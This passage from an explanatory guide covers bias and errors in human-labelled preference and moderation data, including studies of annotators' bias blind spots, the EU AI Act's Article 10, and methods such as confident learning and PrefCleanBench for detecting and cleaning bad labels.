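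2. **Describe each feature in words.** A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, such as "uses emojis". A second model uses that description to mark which response has more of the feature in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks match its values better than chance would allow.
3. **Test whether the feature predicts people's choices.** The researchers fit a separate equation for each feature, which also accounts for length:

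P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature in response A compared with B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α allows for a general tendency to choose one side. Both z and ℓ are measured in standard deviations. Raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^β. For example, if β were 0.4, even odds would become about 60:40.

Before paying any annotators, a developer can run the first two steps to check whether the candidate responses differ in ways that matter, because these steps don't use people's choices.

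Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. They measured how well it predicted people's choices on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readable features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model scored 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so people's choices also depend on things the features miss.

The features also resembled the reasons people gave for their choices. In 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being compared, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is supporting evidence rather than proof, because a language model judged the matches and people can't always explain their own choices accurately.

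The largest effect in the data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) was a dislike of refusals. Refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 points at equal length. When the researchers read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found responses that rightly refused toxic requests but often lost to unsafe answers.

They then trained a small reward model on the LMArena data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard set of tests. It chose the safe response in only 8.9% of the safety tests, below the 25% expected from guessing. After the researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs most affected by the dislike of refusals, accuracy on the safety tests rose to 46.2%. Scores on other skills, such as mathematics, did not clearly change.

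This is strong evidence that a small, identifiable part of a dataset can give a reward model unsafe preferences. However, the improved model still failed more than half of the safety tests. The reversed labels also no longer record what anyone chose, and the experiment didn't compare reversing them with removing them.

### When a preference counts as a bias

The 31-point figure doesn't prove that refusing caused the losses. Movva and colleagues point out that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. Refusals may also be curt or preachy, and voters may dislike the tone. The company could separate these explanations by showing some annotators a blunt refusal and others a friendly one that declines the same request.

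Community Alignment shows that a correlation in human labels can mislead. Responses that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, but when the researchers read the examples, sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The low win rate may not mean that the annotators cared little about the environment, since 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in answers to people who want advice on saving energy.

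Even if a test proves what caused a preference, calling it a bias requires a standard to judge it against. LMArena voters who rejected proper refusals were wrong if the standard is that a chatbot must not help with crimes, but their votes were accurate if the aim was to learn what visitors enjoy. HH-RLHF annotators had the opposite preference, and engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets will train a reward model on contradictory standards.

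Some preferences need no correction. Most Community Alignment annotators liked bulleted lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Neither group is mistaken, and a chatbot could learn which format each user likes. The company should use regression to find suspicious patterns, test their causes with counterfactual pairs, and then compare the results with its published rule, instead of relying on annotators to notice their own biases.

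### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" AI systems to examine their data for bias. The text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page covers training, validation and testing data, and lists annotation, labelling, cleaning and aggregation among the practices developers must manage. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

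Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to look for biases in their data that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must fit the system's purpose and adequately represent the people it affects, with as few errors and gaps as possible. Article 10 doesn't prescribe a test for bias or set an acceptable level, so developers will have to choose and defend a standard.

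These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. The date is 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A filter for chatbot replies would probably not count as high-risk, so the company may never have to comply.

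The amendment also changed the rules on sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity and religion, which developers may need to compare groups. A new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, they may do so only if anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate. Developers of other AI systems may also use sensitive data under the same safeguards, but only for biases serious enough to threaten safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The permission doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

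## Whether people can recognise bias in their own judgements

The company needs much of this testing because annotators mostly can't report their own biases. People often recognise a bias when someone shows them the pattern in their decisions and tells them what to look for. Searching their own thoughts gives them only weak evidence, whether or not they find a bias.

People can miss bias in their own judgements partly because a single label rarely reveals it. In an invented example, an annotator judges 100 borderline replies with slang and 100 equally borderline replies without it, and labels 60 of the first group and 45 of the second "harmful". Slang seems to have changed about 15 of the labels. But because every reply was borderline, the annotator can give a sensible reason for each of the 60 labels, and nobody can tell which 15 would have been different without the slang. The bias is visible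 only in the totals, which annotators don't normally see.

### Remembered reasons and visible patterns

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what influenced their choices. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people often explain a choice by working out a plausible reason for it, much as an observer would. An annotator's explanation can therefore help show how they read the labelling rule, but it isn't enough to establish that slang in the text had no effect on them.

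People also misjudge how much an algorithm has influenced them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

People find bias easier to see in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) had 24 Stanford students rate how strongly they showed eight common biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. The gap was smaller when another class of 30 rated themselves (5.05) and their classmates (5.85).

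The second class did rate themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long work takes. People notice these failings at the time or soon afterwards, which suggests that the blind spot comes partly from a lack of information and not only from vanity. But when the researchers surveyed 76 airport travellers about a wider range of biases, most of the biases that people rarely notice also reflected badly on them. The surveys therefore can't fully separate the two explanations.

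Describing a bias to people may not be enough to make them see it in themselves. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that most people rate themselves this way. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that their ratings had been too favourable. Some of the other 60 may have been better than average, but if only about half of the 91 were, more than 30 of the 79 had overrated themselves.

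In another experiment, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The researchers told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. The researchers then described this self-serving tendency and asked the students how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, students in these 15 pairs rated the influence at 4.30 on average for their partners and 3.57 for themselves. The sample was small, and a second question about bias showed no clear gap between students' ratings of themselves and their partners.

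*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two main causes of the blind spot besides the wish to look good. People rely heavily on introspection, even though bias tends to work without their awareness. They are also convinced that they see things as they are, so they assume that anyone who disagrees is biased. For example, an annotator who remembers thinking only about threats will conclude that slang did not affect their labels. A colleague who sees only the labels will judge by the pattern in them.

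### Presenting people's own ratings as an algorithm's

If people miss their own bias because they remember their reasoning, they should see more of it when they don't know that the decisions they are judging are their own. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) tested this in nine experiments. More than 6,000 people took part, according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*

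In the first experiment, participants rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings. Each listing showed a star rating and the host's name, which suggested that the host was either Black or White. The participants then read about research on how a host's race might bias such ratings. Finally, they looked at a set of ratings and judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced them. Each participant saw one of four sets:

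- their own ratings, correctly identified
- their own ratings, presented as an algorithm's
- their own ratings, presented as another person's
- the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their choices.

People saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm or another person than in ratings they knew were their own. Differences in the ratings can't explain this, because the ratings were the participants' own in all three cases. Further experiments found the same pattern for age, gender and attractiveness, using profiles of drivers as well as hosts.

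Several checks make it less likely that people were just suspicious of algorithms. Participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in those of algorithms trained on the participants' own decisions. They thought star ratings, a legitimate reason to choose a listing, had influenced the algorithm and themselves equally. The people most prone to the bias blind spot were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves. Morewedge adds in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that the effect held for participants in the disadvantaged group, such as women judging gender bias. It also held when participants could earn a bonus for matching the judgement of someone else who saw the same decisions.

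In the last experiment, participants could correct their ratings. They were more likely to correct them when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm, and their corrections made the ratings less biased. This is good evidence that the extra bias they saw was at least partly real.

The experiments show that people can recognise a bias when researchers tell them which one to look for, but they didn't test whether people can discover one unaided. People often miss a bias that nobody points out. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an experiment with 260 people on automated hiring advice, about 60% of those who received biased scores for job applicants didn't notice the bias.

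### Quick and deliberate choices

Annotators who do not want to discriminate may still do so when hurried. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that quick, automatic choices tend to contain more prejudice than careful ones, and that algorithms trained on quick choices will learn more of it.

Researchers asked 981 Americans to choose four films from recommendations by strangers. They assigned the strangers' names at random, so the race and gender a name suggested had nothing to do with the film. Some participants had five minutes and a fast countdown clock, and the others had 15 minutes and a slow one. Rushed participants were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to share their race or gender. For the others, the difference was about 1 point.

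The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same people. On average, the algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher than other films.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less clear result. Rushed participants were no more biased than the others, and neither set clearly favoured their own group. But the algorithms favoured the participants' own group by 3.3 places after training on rushed choices and by 1.9 places after training on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm's predictions average out much of the variation in individual choices, which makes a small, consistent preference easier to detect.

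Turning predictions into decisions can also magnify a preference. Suppose that 51% of the company's annotators would label any borderline reply "harmful" if it contained slang, and 49% would if it didn't. A filter that predicted these percentages perfectly and blocked every reply above 50% would block all the borderline replies with slang and none of the others.

This explains how an algorithm can be more biased than the people it learned from, but not why rushed choices produced the more biased algorithm in the second experiment, even though the people who made them were no more biased than the other group. The researchers trained only one algorithm on each set of choices, so chance differences between the two groups may account for part of the difference between the algorithms.

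The same researchers also audited Facebook's News Feed and friend-suggestion algorithms. In a survey of 300 people, users said they put less thought into reacting to posts than into adding friends. The researchers then had 662 American users rate how much they wanted to see posts near the top of their News Feed, while assistants recorded the apparent race of each person who had posted. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by people of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher. Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable bias of this kind. An audit of 200 users in India found a similar pattern for religion, with a gap of 1.11 places in the News Feed.

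The audits show that the News Feed result wasn't limited to one country or one kind of group, but they are weak evidence that speed was the cause. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, and the researchers compared friend suggestions by how familiar users were with each person, not by how much they wanted to add that person.

None of these studies tested data labelling, but they give the company some reason to avoid rushing its annotators. It could pay by the hour instead of by the reply, and avoid visible countdowns. But giving annotators more time costs more and doesn't remove prejudices that people still hold after careful thought.

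Agan and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, which is to collect careful judgements on a small sample and learn where quick ones differ from them. Suppose that on such a sample, quick annotators label 30% of replies with slang "harmful" and careful ones label 22%, while both label 20% of the other replies "harmful". The company could then adjust the filter:

corrected probability = filter's probability − (quick share − careful share for similar replies)

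The correction would lower the score of a reply with slang from 0.55 to 0.47 and leave the scores of other replies unchanged. It assumes that the careful labels are right, so the company should check some of them against its written rule.

### Showing annotators their past labels

The company could show each annotator how often they labelled replies "harmful" with and without slang. The experiments by Celiktutan and colleagues suggest that some annotators would still resist the conclusion that their labelling is biased. Morewedge said in an interview for *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (Advanced Science News, 2024) that a summary of their own decisions helps people to recognise bias, but that self-protective motives remain a barrier.

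Presenting the labels as an algorithm's would be deceptive. The effect also appeared with real algorithms, so the company could instead train a model to predict each annotator's labels and show that annotator the model's decisions. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader version of this idea, with algorithms as "thought partners" that help people reach more considered judgements.

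Feedback can also wrongly suggest that a careful annotator is biased. Suppose an annotator labels 12 of 40 replies containing slang as harmful (30%), and 9 of 60 replies without it (15%). The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about −2 to 32 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 200 replies of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 7 to 23 points. For the gap to indicate bias, the two sets must also be equally harmful apart from the slang. Counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the slang, are therefore a better basis for feedback than an annotator's ordinary work.

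Participants in the last experiment by Celiktutan and colleagues corrected ratings they had already made, which doesn't show that they would rate new listings more fairly. The company could check whether feedback improves later judgements by giving it to a random half of its annotators and then testing everyone on new pairs. These pairs should include some replies that contain both slang and real threats, because annotators who are anxious to seem fair may start to let such replies through.

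### Asking other people to review the labels

The blind-spot studies suggest that a reviewer will see bias in labels more readily than the annotator who gave them, but the reviewer can still be wrong. If people assume that anyone who disagrees with them is biased, a reviewer may mistake an honest difference in values for prejudice.

Reviewers may also notice some biases more than others. In the experiment with the fake test, students with high scores thought bias had affected their partners much more than themselves (5.00 versus 3.67). Students with low scores saw almost no difference (3.60 versus 3.40), although their partners had an equally self-serving reason to praise the test.

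How harmful people consider biased results can also vary with their background. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (2024), 2,197 people rated the harmfulness of image search results, including some that earlier research had identified as biased. People from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups were more likely to rate the examples as severely harmful, but people from marginalised races didn't show a similar pattern. The study didn't test whether anyone's judgement was correct.

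The company should therefore use reviewers from more than one background, including some from outside the original pool. It should show them all many labels at once, without the annotators' names, and give them matched replies for comparison.

### Hiding irrelevant details

Annotators can't react to information they never see, so hiding it doesn't require anyone to recognise or admit a bias. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, give the example of orchestras that have musicians audition behind a screen, and credit this with increasing the proportion of women. When its annotators judge users' comments, the company could easily hide the users' names and photographs.

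Other details may reveal what the company has hidden. Hertwig and colleagues describe a healthcare algorithm that used patients' past medical costs but not their race. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill White patients. Annotators may likewise guess a user's background from dialect, which the company can't remove without rewriting the comment.

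Hiding a feature can also make judgements less accurate if the feature helps predict the outcome. Women released before trial are less likely to reoffend than men with similar records, so risk scores that ignore gender tend to overestimate women's risk. For example, suppose that among otherwise similar defendants, 40% of men and 20% of women would reoffend, and three-quarters of the defendants are men. A score that ignores gender would give everyone a risk of 35%, which is 15 percentage points too high for the women and 5 too low for the men. Hertwig and colleagues report that including gender could lower the number of people detained, particularly women, without reducing public safety.

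Annotators sometimes need such context too. A slur may be an insult from a stranger but a joke between members of the group it describes. In the experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues, knowing a tweet's dialect may also have helped annotators understand it.

The company could test whether seeing users' details helps annotators by giving the same comments to two randomly chosen groups, one with the user's profile and one without. If the profile changes labels mainly on slurs and in-jokes, where the speaker's identity affects the meaning, annotators probably need it. If a different name changes the label on an ordinary complaint about a late delivery, the company should hide it.

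## Finding and fixing bad labels automatically

Most automated methods for finding bad labels train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels on the rest, and treat a label as suspect if the model gives it a low probability. This costs much less than paying people to label everything again. But because the model learns from the same annotators, it is better at finding labels that break their usual pattern than mistakes they make consistently.

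### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, turned this idea into a method that works with any classifier, and released it as a free software package called cleanlab. For the company's replies, it would work like this:

1. Split the replies into four parts. Train a classifier on three parts, use it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeat until every reply has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
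2. Set a threshold for each label. The threshold for "harmful" is the average probability of "harmful" among replies that annotators labelled harmful, and the threshold for "acceptable" works in the same way.
3. Flag a reply if its probability for the other label reaches that label's threshold. If a reply reaches both thresholds, go by the label with the higher probability.
4. Count the flagged and unflagged replies under each label to estimate how often annotators make each kind of mistake.
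5. Remove the flagged replies and train the final classifier on the rest, giving extra weight to a category if annotators often mislabelled its items.

Take ten invented replies, five with each label:

| Recorded label | Predicted probability of the recorded label | Threshold (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Acceptable | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.25, 0.80 | 0.75 |

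The fourth "harmful" reply has a 0.20 probability of being harmful, so its probability of being acceptable is 0.80. This is above the 0.75 threshold for "acceptable", so the method flags the label. The fourth "acceptable" reply has a 0.75 probability of being harmful, which is above the 0.70 threshold for "harmful", so the method flags that label too. It keeps the other eight labels and estimates that one in five labels of each kind is wrong.

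Separate thresholds matter most when one label is rare. Suppose the classifier was trained on few harmful replies and gives them low probabilities of being harmful, so the "harmful" threshold is 0.40, while the "acceptable" threshold is 0.95. A rule that flagged every label with a probability below 0.50 could flag most of the harmful replies. Confident learning would flag one of them only if its probability of being acceptable was at least 0.95.

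Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true category. Every harmless reply would then be equally likely to be mislabelled "harmful", whatever its content. They consider this assumption reasonable for many datasets, but it doesn't hold when labels have the kind of bias the company is most worried about.

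Suppose annotators wrongly labelled 80% of the harmless replies in slang "harmful" and correctly labelled the other 20% "acceptable". A classifier trained on these labels would give each such reply about a 0.80 probability of being harmful and a 0.20 probability of being acceptable. With the thresholds in the table, the method would flag all the correct labels, because 0.80 is above the 0.70 threshold for "harmful". It would flag none of the wrong ones, because 0.20 is below the 0.75 threshold for "acceptable". After cleaning, every remaining harmless reply in slang would have the label "harmful", and the bias would be worse.

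The flags can still expose faults in a labelling scheme. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader category that includes missiles. Fixing a pattern like this requires changing the categories, because deleting the pictures would leave the overlap in place.

### An audit of ten test sets

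Developers use test sets to choose the best model, so wrong labels in a test set can lead them to choose a worse one. If 5% of the labels in the company's test set were wrong, a perfect filter would score 95%, and a filter that repeated all the annotators' mistakes would score 100%.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten well-known image, text and audio datasets. They showed each flagged item to five Mechanical Turk workers, along with clear examples of the recorded label and the suggested label. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a random sample of the flagged items. Workers said whether the item fitted the recorded label, the suggested one, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded label.

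"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the average test set it examined. The figure ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. It was almost 6% for ImageNet.

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, but the share varied widely. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they confirmed only 54 of 275. Deleting every flagged image would have removed about four good labels for each bad one. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that confident learning's flags on CIFAR-10 did not match the errors people recognised.

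Some of the 3.3% is ambiguity rather than error. The workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 film reviews counted as mislabelled. In ImageNet, a majority chose the software's suggestion for only 1,428 of the 2,916 errors. But the researchers checked only flagged items, so the estimate leaves out every error the software missed.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that a small image model, ResNet-18, would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of originally mislabelled pictures rose by 6%.

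To find out how many label errors a detector misses, someone has to relabel the data from scratch. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, did this for pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of street scenes for training self-driving cars. They found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed, and that even the best detection methods missed up to 66% of these errors. Finding an unlabeled pedestrian is harder than checking an existing label, so the company's software would probably miss fewer errors. Still, if a detector flags only a few labels, that is poor evidence that the dataset is clean.

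### What later audits found

Recent audits have used many language models instead of one classifier. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, including four that test reward models and model judges. On an ordinary hard question, strong models are more likely than weak ones to give the official answer. They looked for questions where the opposite happened. They fitted two curves to each question, one in which an extremely strong model would always give the official answer and one in which it never would. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

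Of the 874 questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong official answer or were a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong official answer. However, GPT-5.4 reached these verdicts by combining the judgements of several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share would be miscounted as an error in the benchmark.

Land and Bikel also read flagged questions to see what had gone wrong. Some benchmarks had marked a response as better because it satisfied a mechanical rule, such as a required format, even though the other response served the user better. Others had copied mistakes from older datasets. Some questions had no single best answer. The audit also found a reward model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while comparable models agreed with 38%. It may have learned the benchmarks' mistakes from overlapping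 training data, which would have raised its score.

Other audits have found problems in many kinds of benchmark. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to examine 168 benchmarks in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, and found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. These include ambiguous instructions and faulty software as well as wrong answers, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier 3.3%. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reviewed public benchmarks for turning text into structured data and reports substantial errors in every one. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated audit of a medical calculation test flagged answers to 40 of 55 kinds of question, and that physicians agreed with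 the audit in all seven cases they reviewed at that stage.

Such errors can change which method looks best. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which models turn questions into database queries. In that audit, correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of methods.

### Training dynamics and influence

Some methods find bad labels by tracking how a model learns during training, not just its final predictions. A classifier usually learns common patterns before it memorises exceptions, so an item with a wrong label often has a high loss early in training. Models also tend to forget mislabelled items, predicting the recorded label at one point in training and a different one later. *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023) lists this among the findings it surveys.

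Influence methods measure how one item affects a model's predictions for others. The direct approach is to train the model with and without the item and compare the results. Data Shapley, a more thorough measure, averages this difference over every possible subset of the other data, but the number of subsets doubles with each added item. For 1,000 replies, that number would have about 300 digits, so researchers use approximations.

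Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, avoid retraining by putting examples into a language model's prompt. They applied the method to the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic preference dataset. For each comparison, software finds 15 others with similar prompts. The language model then gives the probability of the annotator's choice twice, once without help and once after seeing one of the similar comparisons and its recorded choice:

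shift = log(probability with the example) − log(probability without it)

If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the shift is log 0.5, or −0.69, which suggests that the two choices follow different standards. Song and colleagues averaged the shifts for each comparison and flagged about 5% of the comparisons because their averages were unusually low or high. A high average is suspicious because it usually means the model gave the recorded choice a very low probability before it was shown any examples.

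A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found fault with 32.4% of the flagged comparisons and 14.9% of randomly chosen ones. After the researchers trained a model on all the data with DPO, it favoured the recorded choice in 71% of a clean sample, but in only 41% of the comparisons that the judge had faulted. This is good evidence that the faulted labels conflict with the rest of the data, but they aren't necessarily wrong, because sincere choices by an annotator with unusual tastes would conflict in the same way.

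The best version of the cleaned data raised accuracy on the original test set only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%, based on one full training run for each version.

### Three ways to clean preference data

One way to find bad labels in preference data is to use the *reward gap*, which is a reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of −2 means the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 12%. A developer can train several reward models on the dataset, average their gaps for each label and treat the 10–40% of labels with the lowest averages as suspect. But because these models were trained on the same labels, they may have memorised some of the mistakes.

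A committee of reward models trained on other data avoids this problem. Suppose six of them give one pair gaps of +1.0, +0.4, −0.3, −0.5, −1.0 and −2.0, so that four prefer the response the annotator rejected. A majority rule would flag the pair, but a rule requiring all six to disagree with the annotator would not. The models may also share errors, as did Kohli's nine language models, which were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

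The third tool is a model judge, which reads both responses and scores them. The label is suspect if the rejected response gets the higher score. Judges can disagree considerably. When Song and colleagues had three leading models check suspect labels in the HH-RLHF test set, all three agreed on only 48% of pairs. Gemini alone identified 191 errors, but all three models confirmed just 38.

Model judges may also "correct" something unusual that was right. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) asked language models to repair tables in which some well-known films had deliberately been given a different director. With ordinary instructions, commercial models changed 68–100% of these names towards the real director. When told to rely on the evidence in the table, some models still changed up to 40%. The company could have the same problem if an expert's label contradicted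 a common belief.

### PrefCleanBench

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Eight used reward gaps, a committee of six public reward models, or GPT-4o as a judge. The other five used rougher signs of quality, such as how many topics a prompt covers. Some methods removed suspect pairs, and others flipped them so that the rejected response became the chosen one.

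Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method. UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4, and the other three rely at least partly on human annotators. They then used DPO to train a small Llama model on each version and had a separate reward model score its answers. These are the average scores for the eight main methods, where higher is better:

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
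|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most of the committee rejects | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs that the whole committee rejects | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Flip those pairs | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Remove pairs with the lowest reward gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Flip those pairs | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
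| Remove pairs that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip those pairs | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing the pairs that most of the committee rejected gave the highest score on all four datasets, even with the five rougher methods included in the comparison. It also raised the score in 26 of 28 tests with other training algorithms and in 11 of 16 with other language models.

Flipping labels was often worse than not cleaning the data at all, with lower scores in 17 of 20 cases across the five methods that did it. Yeh and Li found a likely reason when they examined 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any details. Both responses were often generic or made up, so neither deserved to win. Other rejected labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong. Flipping is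 safer when there is a separate reason to think the opposite choice is right, as with the unsafe preferences against refusals in the LMArena data.

The eight methods that removed data gave a lower score than no cleaning in 13 of 32 cases. In PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but also removing those that most of the models rejected raised it to 8.48, which is hard to explain. Chance differences between training runs may therefore account for some of the gaps in the table.

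### When the cleaner and the scorer share a bias

The main weakness of PrefCleanBench is that models did both the cleaning and the scoring. Reward models often learn from similar data and may share biases, such as scoring long answers too highly. If so, cleaning can make a model's answers longer but no better, and the scorer will still score them higher.

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of equally good responses, annotators chose the longer response 500 times and the shorter one 500 times. A committee biased toward longer responses rejects 100 of the choices for the shorter response and 20 of the choices for the longer one. After cleaning, 480 of the remaining 880 choices, or 55%, are for the longer response. A chatbot trained on these data will learn to write longer responses, and a reward model with the same bias will give it a higher score.

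As a precaution, Yeh and Li kept the reward model that did the scoring off the committee. They also tried two other scorers, and removing the pairs that most of the committee rejected came first in six of eight comparisons. But one of the extra scorers came from the same family as a committee member, and any scorer trained on similar preferences could favor the same responses as the committee.

GPT-4o also compared answers from the models trained on cleaned data with those from the model trained on uncleaned data. The reported rate counts ties as successes, so a model can score above 50% without being better. On UltraFeedback, for instance, removing pairs with small reward gaps gave a rate of 68%, although the average reward fell.

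People checked only 50 examples, all from Anthropic-HH, and their verdicts agreed well with GPT-4o's. This makes it more likely that the improvement on that dataset was real, but it provides little evidence about the other three. Yeh and Li also point out that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are really wrong. The benchmark therefore can't measure how many bad labels a method missed or how many good ones it removed. In a better test, people who took no part in the labelling would compare answers of similar length from the two models.

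### How cleaning deletes rare cases

A correct label on an unusual item can look like a mistake. In the audit of ten test sets, confident learning wrongly flagged images such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane, correctly labelled as an aeroplane. Methods based on training dynamics have the same problem. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) found that models often mistake rare items for common ones because they learn common categories first. A high loss on a rare item is therefore weak evidence that its label is wrong.

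Automatic cleaning can discard a lot of data. *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (2023) used cleanlab on 25 text datasets and removed about 135,000 texts, or 17%. It warns that the process can remove a disproportionate share of the texts in rare categories.

Deleting unusual items can also cancel out the benefit of removing mistakes. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested several ways of removing suspect labels from data on 870,514 apps, and none of them improved the model. Flipping the 7,598 labels that three detectors all flagged didn't help either. The paper concludes that the flagged apps held useful information. It adds that the test set probably contained the same kinds of error as the training set, so some real improvements would have counted as mistakes.

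Song and colleagues protect rare prompts with a uniqueness score. Each comparison has 15 neighbours, and the score depends on how many other comparisons count it as one of theirs:

uniqueness = 1 − (number of comparisons that count it as a neighbour / 15)

They never delete a comparison with a score above 0.9, meaning one that is among the neighbours of at most one other comparison. The rule protected the most isolated 1.5% of prompts and spared only 39 of the comparisons the judge had faulted. The company could use a similar rule for its replies.

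### How cleaning deletes minority views

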